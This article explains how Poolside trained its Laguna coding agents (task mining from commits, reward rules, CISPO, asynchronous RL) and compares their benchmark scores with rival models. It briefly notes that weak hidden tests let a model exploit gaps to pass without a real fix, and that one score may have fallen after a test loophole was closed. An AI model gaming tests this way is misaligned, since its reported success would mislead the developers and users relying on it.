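The second stage focused on agent work. About 30% of the tokens came from coding sessions without reasoning, which another developer's openly available model had generated. Another 45% came from similar sessions with reasoning, and 3% came from maths problems for agents. The remaining 22% was non-agentic material, which Poolside included to preserve the model's other skills.

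Agent sessions made up 78% of this stage's training mix by these figures, but Poolside gives about 85% elsewhere in the same report. The numbers may come from different versions of the mix, or Poolside may count some of the remaining material as agentic.

Poolside trained the Laguna models from scratch, but they first learned how to behave as agents largely by imitating another developer's model. Poolside doesn't name this teacher model. Imitation mostly trains the student to continue the teacher's steps and gives it little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that practice.

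### Turning public commits into tasks

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need large numbers of coding tasks with solutions that a computer can check. Poolside makes many of these tasks from commits, the recorded changes in a software project's history. For example, a commit might fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February and add a test for that date. Poolside would give the agent the unfixed code and a description of the problem drawn from the commit. It would hide the new test and keep the programmer's fix as a reference solution.

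Poolside then checks that each task's hidden tests pass with the reference solution and fail on the unchanged code. If the calendar test passed without the fix, an agent could succeed by doing nothing. The test could also fail even with the fix, perhaps because an old library no longer installs, and then no agent could succeed.

Poolside keeps 30,000 to 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 commits, or 13% to 25%. The two-sided check accounts for only part of this reduction. Poolside also filters by the repository's popularity and code quality, and sometimes keeps just one task per repository for variety.

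This check only shows that the tests fail without the original fix and pass with it, so a task can pass the check and still have poor tests. A hidden test might call a function by the name the original programmer chose, so a correct fix that uses a different name would fail. A test might also accept a fix that works for only one leap year, and a model can learn to exploit such gaps.

For fine-tuning, Poolside trains Laguna on sessions in which a teacher model attempts the surviving tasks. In reinforcement learning, Laguna attempts the tasks itself, and the project's tests determine the reward. Poolside's platform for running such tasks covers about a million repositories. Some need extra work to build, and AI agents increasingly write the build instructions for these.

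### Teaching the models to follow instructions

An agent session usually starts with a system message that sets rules, such as which tools to avoid or what format to use. Poolside found that reinforcement learning tended to make the model forget how to follow these rules unless it was explicitly trained to follow them. Without that training, over half of agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke its instructions before its code was evaluated.

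It isn't clear how these violations led to a zero, because Poolside's published reward rules don't include a check that the model obeyed the system message. Poolside may have used such a check in earlier experiments, or the violations may have made the attempts fail in other ways.

Poolside generated extra requirements to suit each coding task and put them in the system message. A teacher model then solved the task while following those requirements, and Poolside used its sessions as training data. Each task appeared with several different system messages, so the model being trained couldn't just learn one fixed set of rules.

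Poolside measured progress with a second model that splits a system message into separate requirements and judges whether the agent met each one. Poolside compared its judgments with human ratings. The company also added requirements to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and tracked the share of tasks the agent solved and how well it followed the requirements.

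These experiments led Poolside to a simpler method, which dropped the original system messages and used plain templates for the requirements. Poolside reports that the training improved results on the modified benchmark and raised the ordinary pass rate, but gives no figures for either.

### Training on other harnesses

Most of Poolside's agent training uses the pool harness, but customers may run the models in other harnesses, which describe tools and manage long sessions differently. Poolside therefore added 1.3 billion tokens of sessions from other harnesses, including OpenHands, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, to the fine-tuning data. It kept each harness's particular behaviours, such as starting helper agents, summarising overlong sessions or inserting reminders.

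Poolside found in internal tests that this variety helped the models generalise. But 1.3 billion tokens is only about 3% of the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning took place in pool. Poolside still tells users on its website that all Laguna models perform best in pool. The small share of training on other harnesses probably reduces the models' dependence on pool without removing it, since the later S 2.1 model has trouble with formatting when tool descriptions are unfamiliar.

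### One attempt, from container to reward

During reinforcement learning, the models practised changing code repositories, doing command-line jobs such as system administration, and solving maths problems by writing and running code. The maths tasks helped preserve the reasoning that the models had learned earlier.

To begin an attempt at the calendar task, a program called an actor would pick the task and start a container, an isolated environment holding the project and the software it needs. The actor then runs pool on the task, using a recent copy of the model on a separate server. Pool carries out the model's requests in the container until the model stops or runs out of time or steps.

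The verifier then runs the project's tests on the changed code. For a command-line job, it inspects the final state of the container, and for a maths problem it compares the final number with the known answer. The platform deletes the container, and the actor stores the scored attempt for the trainer, the software that updates the model. Several thousand containers run at any moment.

Poolside stores the exact tokens the model produced, because converting them to text and back can change them. If the model wrote "calendar" as "cal" and "endar", but the software later encoded it as one token, training would adjust the probability of a token the model never chose. Even a missing newline can noticeably harm a deployed model, so after every step Poolside also checks that the message format in training exactly matches the one customers use.

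Before reinforcement learning, Poolside measured how often the starting model solved each task and dropped those it always or never solved. It sampled the rest in proportion to their failure rate, so a task with a 10% success rate came up nine times as often as one with a 90% rate. Some groups of attempts at hard tasks will fail entirely and teach the model little, but these tasks remain useful for longer as the model improves.

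### What earned a reward?

Poolside checks each finished attempt in the order below, and the first check that fails sets the reward.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call or message | −0.1 |
| Stopping before a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| Running out of time or steps | 0 |
| Verifier rejects the result | 0 |
| Verifier accepts the result | 1 |

The penalty for stopping early makes the reward for giving up lower than the reward for trying and failing. Without it, a model would lose nothing by quitting after one step on a task it was likely to fail. Poolside applies the formatting penalty only to the last turn, which discourages malformed output without outweighing the verifier's result.

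When a tool request causes an error, a separate penalty of 0.05 applies to only the tokens of that step. All other feedback applies to the whole attempt, so if the model spends 20 steps on a wrong idea and then fixes the bug, training reinforces those 20 steps too. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, but the model learns slowly this way which steps matter.

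### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means more on a hard task than on an easy one. Poolside therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares every attempt with the others in its group. The difference between an attempt's reward and this baseline is its advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k r_k}{\sum_{k \neq i} n_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in it, excluding tool output. The baseline $b_i$ is the average reward of the other attempts, with longer ones counting for more. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

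For example, suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Attempt | Length (thousand tokens) | Reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 40/90 = 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 50/80 = 0.63 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 50/70 = 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 0.83 |

The baseline for attempt 1 is 40/90, because the other three attempts total 90,000 tokens and 40,000 of those are in attempt 4, which earned a reward of 1. If all four attempts had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, so Poolside drops tasks that the model always or never solves.

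The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts in its group, weighted by length. This weighting suits Poolside's training, in which every token counts equally, so longer attempts affect the model more. Without the weights, each success in a group of two successes and two failures would have an advantage of 0.67, and each failure −0.67.

The weights also move the advantages of longer attempts further from zero. The average reward per token across all four attempts is 0.5, and leaving out a long attempt changes that average more than leaving out a short one. Attempt 4 therefore gets a larger positive advantage per token than attempt 1, although both solved the task. Among the failed attempts, the longest gets the most negative advantage per token.

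### Why CISPO?

By the time the trainer uses an attempt, the model has usually changed since producing it. The training method has to correct for this. For each token $y_t$, Poolside computes the ratio of its probability under the current model, $\pi_\theta$, to its probability under the model that wrote it, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. The ratio then weights the token's contribution to the loss, which training tries to reduce:

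$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}, \qquad L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{clip}(\rho_t, 0, 5)\; A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big]$$

Both probabilities also depend on the text before the token. If a token's probability has risen from 2% to 3%, the ratio is 1.5 and the token gets a weight of 1.5. If it has risen from 1% to 8%, the ratio is 8, but clipping reduces the weight to 5. The lower limit of 0 has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

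This method, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization), comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model. The report identifies a problem with an older method, GRPO, which also compares attempts within a group but limits the ratio much more tightly, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the ratio for a token from a good attempt exceeds the upper limit, the model temporarily stops learning from that token.

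That limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a 90% probability can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, while one at 1% exceeds the limit once its probability passes 1.2%. In MiniMax's experiments, GRPO dropped rare words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its approach. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be an unusual decision to abandon a fix and start again.

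CISPO caps the token's weight, not its whole contribution. Every token therefore still provides a learning signal, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. On a competition maths test, MiniMax's CISPO run matched DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps.

A third method, GSPO, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a ratio for a single token is too noisy to correct for changes in the model, so they use one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for its length.

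| | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio covers | one token | whole response | one token |
| When the ratio exceeds the upper limit in a good attempt | the token stops contributing | the whole response stops contributing | the token contributes with a capped weight |

Zheng and colleagues' argument is especially relevant to mixture-of-experts models such as Laguna. In a 48-layer Qwen model, one training update changed about 10% of the experts that processed the same response. A token's probability can change sharply when it goes through different experts, which makes its ratio unreliable. With GRPO, they had to record which experts each token had used and reuse them during training, but GSPO worked without this step.

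Poolside nevertheless chose CISPO after testing it against both alternatives, because it gave the best combination of final quality and stability. Poolside hasn't published the scores, and its report doesn't mention reusing recorded experts. The cap of 5 limits the damage from any single token but doesn't remove the noise that Zheng and colleagues describe.

Independent evidence mostly supports Poolside's choice of CISPO. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared existing methods in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training, and several GSPO runs suddenly got worse. Restarting from an earlier copy fixed this for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model, the type that GSPO should suit best. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 made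 no significant difference to CISPO, so Poolside's exact setting probably matters little.

CISPO's advantage over methods like GRPO may be mainly efficiency. In Khatri and colleagues' first comparison, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. But when they swapped DAPO into their final recipe, which included several other improvements, the ceiling stayed about the same. Most of their experiments also used maths problems, which need far fewer steps than repairing a repository. Poolside isn't the only developer to use CISPO for models that act as agents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using it for later models of this kind, again with a lower limit of zero.

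### Why attempts and training run in parallel

Some coding attempts finish in a few steps, while others involve many rounds of edits and tests. If the trainer waited for every attempt in a batch, most GPUs would sit idle until the slowest attempt finished. Poolside therefore runs attempts and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The actors, which run the attempts, keep producing new ones while the trainer takes finished ones from a queue.

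Poolside used two to three times as many GPUs to run the model's attempts as to train it. After every two training steps, the trainer sends its new weights to the servers that run the model. For M.1, each transfer is about 450 GB and takes up to five seconds.

A long attempt can therefore begin with one version of the model and end with another. Poolside updates the weights only between steps, so each response comes from a single version, which is an assumption behind the ratio $\rho_t$. It also clears the KV cache at each update, so the model then has to reprocess the session so far.

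The KV cache also limits how many attempts can run at once. At the 131,072-token limit that Poolside used for reinforcement learning, one M.1 attempt needs up to 18.8 GB of cache, even in FP8. Poolside also tested FP8 weights and saw no instability, but they widened the gap between the probabilities that the servers and the trainer computed. Poolside kept 16-bit weights in case this effect built up over many days.

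Such small numerical differences can greatly affect results. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's last layer at 32 bits, both in training and when running the model, raised the eventual success rate on their maths problems from 52% to 61%. Poolside reduces the risk by using the same model code for both.

### What does stale data do?

An attempt becomes stale as the model changes during and after it. The more the model changes, the less the attempt reflects what the current model would do. The ratio partly corrects for this, but large corrections make training noisy, and clipping the ratio adds bias.

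*GAC* (2026) reports that in experiments with plain GRPO, training got worse as staleness grew from 8 steps to 16, and collapsed at 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the highest stable learning rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps between updates to the servers' weights. A team that updates the servers half as often therefore has to cut the learning rate by about half to keep training equally stable.

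A little staleness appears to do no harm. Khatri and colleagues got equally good results whether they let the trainer run up to four steps ahead or up to eight. *DORA* (2026) explains why stale attempts can look worse than they are. Attempts that were one version old succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, and were 47% longer. Harder tasks take longer, so they are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. The gap disappeared when the comparison took difficulty into account. This result covers only how often stale attempts succeed, so it doesn't show what the model learns from them.

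Poolside discards any attempt that is more than 10 training steps old, a limit it chose from earlier experiments. A stricter limit would keep the data fresher but can force machines to wait (*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, 2026). No attempt in the Laguna runs reached the limit, because Poolside had enough GPUs producing attempts for the number training on them. The data's age therefore stayed close to the range that worked well for Khatri and colleagues, although they used a different model and tasks.

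### On-policy or off-policy?

Poolside's documents use different terms for this method. In the launch announcement, Kant and Warner call it "async on-policy" reinforcement learning, while the XS.2 model card uses "async off-policy". The longer release post uses "on-policy" in one place and later describes the training as off-policy "to some degree".

Poolside's training is off-policy because it deliberately uses attempts from slightly older versions of the model, while on-policy training uses only attempts from the current version. Differences in numerical precision add to the mismatch. If the training were strictly on-policy, every ratio would equal 1 and Poolside wouldn't need CISPO's correction. "On-policy" may have been meant to convey that the model learns from its own recent attempts instead of a fixed collection from another model, but the usual word for that is "online", which Poolside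 also uses.

Poolside reports that its reinforcement learning runs stayed stable and kept improving for many days without the extra terms some developers add to keep a model's choices varied. But it hasn't published agentic scores from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' coding skill came from that training and how much from imitating the teacher.

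## How does Laguna M.1 score on coding benchmarks?

In Poolside's May 2026 tests, Laguna M.1 solved 74.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs. Across four coding benchmarks, it did better than Devstral 2, about as well as GLM-4.7, and worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. Vals AI, an independent testing company, measured a much lower score for M.1 using a different harness.

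### What do the four benchmarks measure?

Each benchmark gives the agent a task in its own container and runs automatic tests on the result.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Issues in 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 projects in 9 programming languages |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 731 | 11 projects in several languages |
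| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Command-line jobs inspired by real work |

SWE-bench, the project that maintains Verified and Multilingual, drew Verified from an older collection of 2,294 issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, and three of them checked each one for a clear description and suitable tests. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to time estimates in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 455 of the 500 tasks take an hour or less.

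SWE-Bench Pro aims at longer pieces of work. Its projects include Ansible, which automates the setup of servers, and Tutanota, an encrypted email service.

Terminal-Bench covers more than repairing code. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced version 2.0, describes the benchmark's tasks as inspired by problems from real workflows. They include cracking the password of a compressed archive, repairing the memory management of the OCaml programming language and installing Windows 3.11. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in SWE-bench Verified.

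### One task from start to finish

One example task in Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* starts from a report of a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. In the report, the function identify_format, which works out what type of file a user is reading or writing, crashes with the error "tuple index out of range". This means the code asked for an item beyond the end of a list.

The agent receives the bug report and a copy of Astropy from just before the fix. It might call the function with an invented file name, such as results.ecsv, and get the same crash. The error message would lead it to a check for FITS, a common file format in astronomy. The check returns true if the file name ends in .fits. Otherwise it reads the first item in a list of extra arguments, which is empty in this case. The agent could change the check to return false for any file name without a FITS ending, run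 Astropy's existing tests and finish.

The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. At least one fails on the original code, because it gives the check the name of a non-FITS file, which the check should reject. Others already passed and must still pass, so a fix that stops Astropy from recognising real FITS files would fail. The agent gets credit only if all of these tests pass, so a nearly correct fix scores zero. How well the code is written doesn't affect the score.

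Poolside trained M.1 on many tasks with the same form as these benchmark tasks, which it made from public commits.

Terminal-Bench graders inspect what the agent leaves behind in the container. In one task, the agent has to write a file, main.py.c, that works as both a Python and a C program. The original grader also required this to be the only file in its folder, so an agent that tested the program by compiling it there would fail because of the leftover file. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says Poolside removed that requirement for its own tests.

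### M.1 beside its rivals

Poolside published one set of scores at release and another in its May report. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt. Poolside's figures are averaged over several runs.

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1, April | 226 / 23 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 40.7 |
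| Laguna M.1, May | 226 / 23 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| Devstral 2 | 123 / 123 | 72.2 | 61.3 | – | 32.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 / 32 | 73.8 | 66.7 | – | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 / 17 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not public | 79.6 | – | – | 59.1 |

M.1 beats Devstral 2 on all three benchmarks where both have scores. In the May figures, it leads by about 2 points on each of the two SWE-bench tests and 13 on Terminal-Bench.

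How M.1 compares with GLM-4.7 changed between April and May. In April, M.1 was ahead only on Multilingual, by 0.6 points. In May, it was behind by 3.6 points on Multilingual but ahead by 0.8 on Verified and 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. A lead of 0.8 points means little, since the scores of Poolside's later XS 2.1 model vary by about that much from run to run.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B beat M.1 on all four benchmarks in both months. Qwen's lead in May is less than 2 points on Verified and Pro, and more than 6 on Multilingual and Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek's lead reaches 10 points on Multilingual and 11 on Terminal-Bench. Both models store more parameters than M.1 but use fewer per token, and DeepSeek uses little more than half as many as M.1. Poolside calls M.1 "competitive" with the best open models in its weight class, which is fair for Verified and Pro but generous for Terminal-Bench.

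These comparisons are also less exact than they look in the table. Poolside ran M.1 in its own harness and took most of the other models' scores from their developers' announcements, so the tools and settings differed between models.

Between April and May, Poolside extended M.1's context window to 256,000 tokens. Randery links the higher Terminal-Bench score to this change in *Long context update*. But Poolside also raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, so the longer window may not account for the whole increase. The Multilingual score fell, possibly because Poolside had closed a loophole in the test.

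Some second-hand figures for M.1 are wrong. LabIndex, a website that collects data about models, lists M.1 at 73.3% on Multilingual and 56.9% on Terminal-Bench, but those are DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores. It also ranks M.1 above all five of its rivals on Verified, although three of them score higher.

### Why isn't M.1 further ahead of XS.2?

M.1 has almost seven times as many parameters as XS.2 and took nearly eight times as much computation to pre-train. Yet it leads by only 3 to 10 points in the May scores, and the gaps were almost the same in April. Poolside tested both models in the same harness with the same settings, so this comparison is more reliable than the ones with other companies' models.

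Comparing the lead with those in two other model families helps show whether it is unusually small. The table gives the larger model's lead over the smaller one in each family, in percentage points.

| | Laguna M.1 over XS.2 | Qwen3.5-397B over 35B | Devstral 2 over Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total parameters | 6.8 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Ratio of active parameters | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
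| SWE-bench Multilingual | 5.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2.9 | 6.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 10.1 |

Larger models normally have only small leads over smaller ones in the same family on these benchmarks. The gaps between the two Devstral models are almost identical to Laguna's, and the Qwen gaps are only 2 to 4 points wider. One likely reason is that many SWE-bench tasks are short repairs that a small model can manage. The Laguna models also learned agent work from the same kind of teacher sessions, which probably made them more alike. All three families show their widest gap on Terminal-Bench, where broader knowledge should help more because the tasks cover many unusual tools and file formats.

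M.1's age probably explains some of its difference from Qwen, because the newer XS.2 had a better data mix with less repetition. XS.2's newer attention design matters less, since it mainly saved computation. M.1 and XS.2 had nearly the same post-training.

Training a model of M.1's size on the newer data would settle the question, but Poolside hasn't done so. The closest substitute is Laguna S 2.1, which has about half of M.1's total parameters and a third of its active ones. Poolside reports that it scores 78.5% on Multilingual and 59.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, 15 and 10 points above M.1. Better post-training may have contributed, but M.1's size clearly wasn't what limited its scores. Even XS 2.1, which is no bigger than XS.2, has caught up with M.1 on Multilingual at 63.1%, according to Poolside's documentation, though it remains 8 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

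### What did independent tests find?

Vals AI ran SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a command line. Every model in the table below used it, so differences between harnesses don't affect the ranking, although this harness may suit some models better than others.

| Model | Published score | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | 74.6 | 57.6 | −17.0 |
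| Devstral 2 | 72.2 | 62.8 | −9.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.8 | 69.4 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 77.4 | −2.2 |

M.1 drops the most and falls below Devstral 2. However, Vals AI's figures for the Laguna models are inconsistent. It gives M.1 an overall score of 58%, but its breakdown by difficulty has M.1 solving 80% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes, 61% of those that take up to an hour and 24% of those that take up to four hours. That works out to about 65% of all tasks, which would put M.1 slightly above Devstral 2. The same calculation for Devstral 2 matches its overall score. Vals AI doesn't explain the mismatch, so either figure for M.1 could be right. Both are well below Poolside's figure and below GLM-4.7's score.

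XS.2 scored 55.2% in the main ranking, or about 64% in the breakdown. M.1 leads it by only 1 to 2 points here, an even smaller gap than in Poolside's tests. In the breakdown, the two models score about the same on tasks that take up to an hour, and M.1 solves about three more of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours.

The unfamiliar harness probably contributed to M.1's low score, since most of its agent training used pool. A limit on reply length may also have lowered the score. White (2026), in *Poolside AI Has Entered The Chat*, tried M.1 through Poolside's API in four harnesses. M.1 worked normally in pool, but in the other three, replies were limited to about 8,000 tokens and tool requests were cut off almost immediately. If Vals AI's test had the same limit, some of M.1's failures came from the API rather than the model. M.1 also used 4.6 million tokens per task in that test, three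 times as many as GLM-4.7, which could be a sign of repeated failed steps.

While building a monitoring dashboard over a weekend, White found that M.1 often succeeded on the first try where MiniMax M2.7, which has higher benchmark scores, struggled. This is one person's experience over about five days, with no controlled comparison, but the job was longer and less defined than the benchmark tasks.

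Vals AI also tested both models on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. M.1 solved 34.1% of the tasks and XS.2 solved 25.8%. This 8-point gap is close to the 10-point gap Poolside measured on version 2.0, so outside evidence supports M.1's advantage over XS.2 at command-line work.

The Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and most of the models it retested scored higher afterwards, so the new version alone is unlikely to explain why M.1 scored lower in Vals AI's test than in Poolside's. Vals AI also used a different harness, Terminus 2. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that results on this benchmark reflect the model and harness together, because the harness can make a big difference.

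### Where does M.1 stand in late 2026?

Newer models have left M.1 far behind. Each row of the table compares scores on the same version of a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Laguna M.1 | Newer model | Source of the newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.6 | 97.0 (Claude Opus 5) | Vals AI, September |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 63.1 | 78.5 (Laguna S 2.1) | Poolside, July |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | 49.2 | 80.3 (Claude Fable 5) | Poolside, July |
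| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 45.8 | 73.2 (GPT-5.5) | Vals AI, June |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 34.1 | 87.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Vals AI, October |

Vals AI tested both models on two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and used the same harness for both models on each. M.1 ranks 80th of 88 entries on SWE-bench Verified and 73rd of 76 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Even Poolside's own figure for M.1 on SWE-bench Verified, 74.6%, is more than 20 points below Claude Opus 5's score.

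Much smaller models have overtaken it too. Qwen 3.8 27B, with about an eighth of M.1's parameters, scored 86.0% in Vals AI's test of SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new models because the best ones solve nearly all of it. It retired Terminal-Bench 2.0 for the same reason about five weeks after Poolside released M.1, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

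## Does Laguna XS.2 outperform Gemma 4?

By Poolside's figures, Laguna XS.2 beats the largest Gemma 4 model on three of four coding benchmarks and loses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. XS.2 is probably better at repairing code, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the Gemma scores come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which competes with both companies and used a different harness. Gemma is better at command-line work, and independent results support this.

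The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | XS.2, April | XS.2, May | Gemma 4 31B | XS.2's lead in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.2 | 69.9 | 52.0 | +17.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 62.4 | 57.7 | 51.7 | +6.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 44.5 | 46.3 | 35.7 | +10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.1 | 35.7 | 42.9 | −7.2 |

Between April and May, XS.2 gained 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench and lost 4.7 on Multilingual. M.1's scores moved by similar amounts, so Poolside's new test settings probably caused the changes, rather than anything particular to XS.2. The Gemma scores stayed the same, so the new settings alone cut XS.2's lead on Multilingual almost in half.

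Laguna XS.2 solved about 90 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than Gemma 4 did, and about six fewer of the 89 in Terminal-Bench. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the four differences, because Poolside averaged its scores over several runs, and even single-benchmark results for the later XS 2.1 vary by less than 3 points.

### What is Gemma 4?

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models that Google released at the start of April 2026 under the same Apache 2.0 licence as XS.2. According to Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, the family launched in four sizes. E2B and E4B are small models for phones and similar devices, the 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion active parameters, and the 31B is dense. Google added a 12-billion-parameter model later.

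Gemma is a general-purpose family. All its models accept images as well as text, and some also accept audio. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists more than 140 languages in the training data and suggests uses such as writing poems and marketing copy or reading scanned documents. XS.2 handles only text, and much of its training data is code and related material.

Gemma's strengths are clearer in chat. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists a June 2026 rating of 1451 for Gemma 4 31B on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Qwen3.5-397B had a similar rating, 1444, but it is 24 points ahead of Gemma on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair code in a repository.

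Still, Google also advertised Gemma 4 for agents and as an offline coding assistant. The four benchmarks are a fair test of those uses but cover only a small part of what Gemma is for.

### Where do the Gemma scores come from?

Google's technical report has no scores for Poolside's four benchmarks. It reports that the 31B model scored 80.0% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming-contest problems, and 36.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a harder selection of command-line tasks.

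Poolside therefore used figures from an April 2026 announcement, carried by Alibaba Cloud, in which the Qwen team compared its new model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with others. Poolside disclosed the source in a footnote to its release post. Its general rule was to use the highest published score for each rival, so that Poolside's own setup couldn't put other models at a disadvantage.

That rule works better for the other open models in Poolside's table, whose developers ran the tests themselves and had an incentive to get good results. Only Gemma's scores come from a competitor. The two setups also differ in several ways.

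| | XS.2, tested by Poolside in May | Gemma 4 31B, tested by the Qwen team |
|---|---|---|
| Harness for the SWE-bench tests | pool | the Qwen team's own, with a command line and file-editing tools |
| Harness for Terminal-Bench | pool | Terminus 2 |
| Context window for the SWE-bench tests | 256,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks | patched by Poolside | corrected by the Qwen team |
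| Machine for Terminal-Bench | 32 processors, 48 GB | 32 processors, 48 GB |

The harness is the biggest concern, because Poolside trained XS.2 in the pool harness, while Gemma was tested with tools the Qwen team had built for its own models. When Vals AI tested XS.2 in an unfamiliar harness, the model scored 55.2% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 15 points below Poolside's figure. A difference that large could account for most of XS.2's lead over Gemma on that benchmark.

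The smaller Gemma model's results add to the doubt. In the Qwen team's tests, Gemma 4 26B-A4B solved only 17.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a third of the 31B model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the team used a public harness, it solved 34.2%, four-fifths of the 31B model's score. Gemma models may have had trouble with the file-editing tools in the Qwen team's harness, which would have lowered their scores on all three SWE-bench tests.

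But the smaller model may be bad at long tasks. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it comes within 3 points of the 31B model on LiveCodeBench, where each problem needs one answer, but scores 14.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 36.0% for the 31B. These are Google's own figures, so the Qwen team's harness can't have caused this gap.

The Qwen team also found Gemma weak in a different harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. On NL2Repo, which tests building a whole repository from a written description, Gemma 4 31B scored 15.5, behind Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 20.5 and the dense Qwen3.5-27B at 27.3. Gemma beat both of those models on the team's test of building web pages, so the team's tests didn't put it at a disadvantage across the board. Its weakness at repository work probably isn't just a fault of one harness.

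### Do independent tests agree?

No independent tester appears to have published scores for both finished models in the same harness. The closest substitutes are separate tests of each.

On SWE-bench Verified, even XS.2's lower score from Vals AI is 3 points above the Qwen team's figure for Gemma. Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty implies a score of about 64%, which would make the lead 12 points. XS.2 ran in an unfamiliar harness in Vals AI's test, so this comparison favours it less than Poolside's does, although the two models' scores still come from different setups. The 6-point lead on Multilingual is less secure, because a change of harness can easily shift a score by that much.

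On Terminal-Bench, results from outside testers favour Gemma more strongly than Poolside's own table does. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *Gemma 4 31B* results page that Gemma solved 43.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI measured 25.8% for XS.2 on the same version. Part of this 18-point gap may come from differences between the two testers, or from the reply-length limit that may have affected Vals AI's tests of the Laguna models.

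XS.2's loss to Gemma on Terminal-Bench is better supported than its three wins, because different testers got similar command-line results for Gemma. Artificial Analysis measured 36.4% on Terminal-Bench Hard, almost the same as Google's 36.0%, and its score for Gemma on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is close to the Qwen team's 42.9% on version 2.0. But all of Gemma's SWE-bench scores in Poolside's comparison come from one source.

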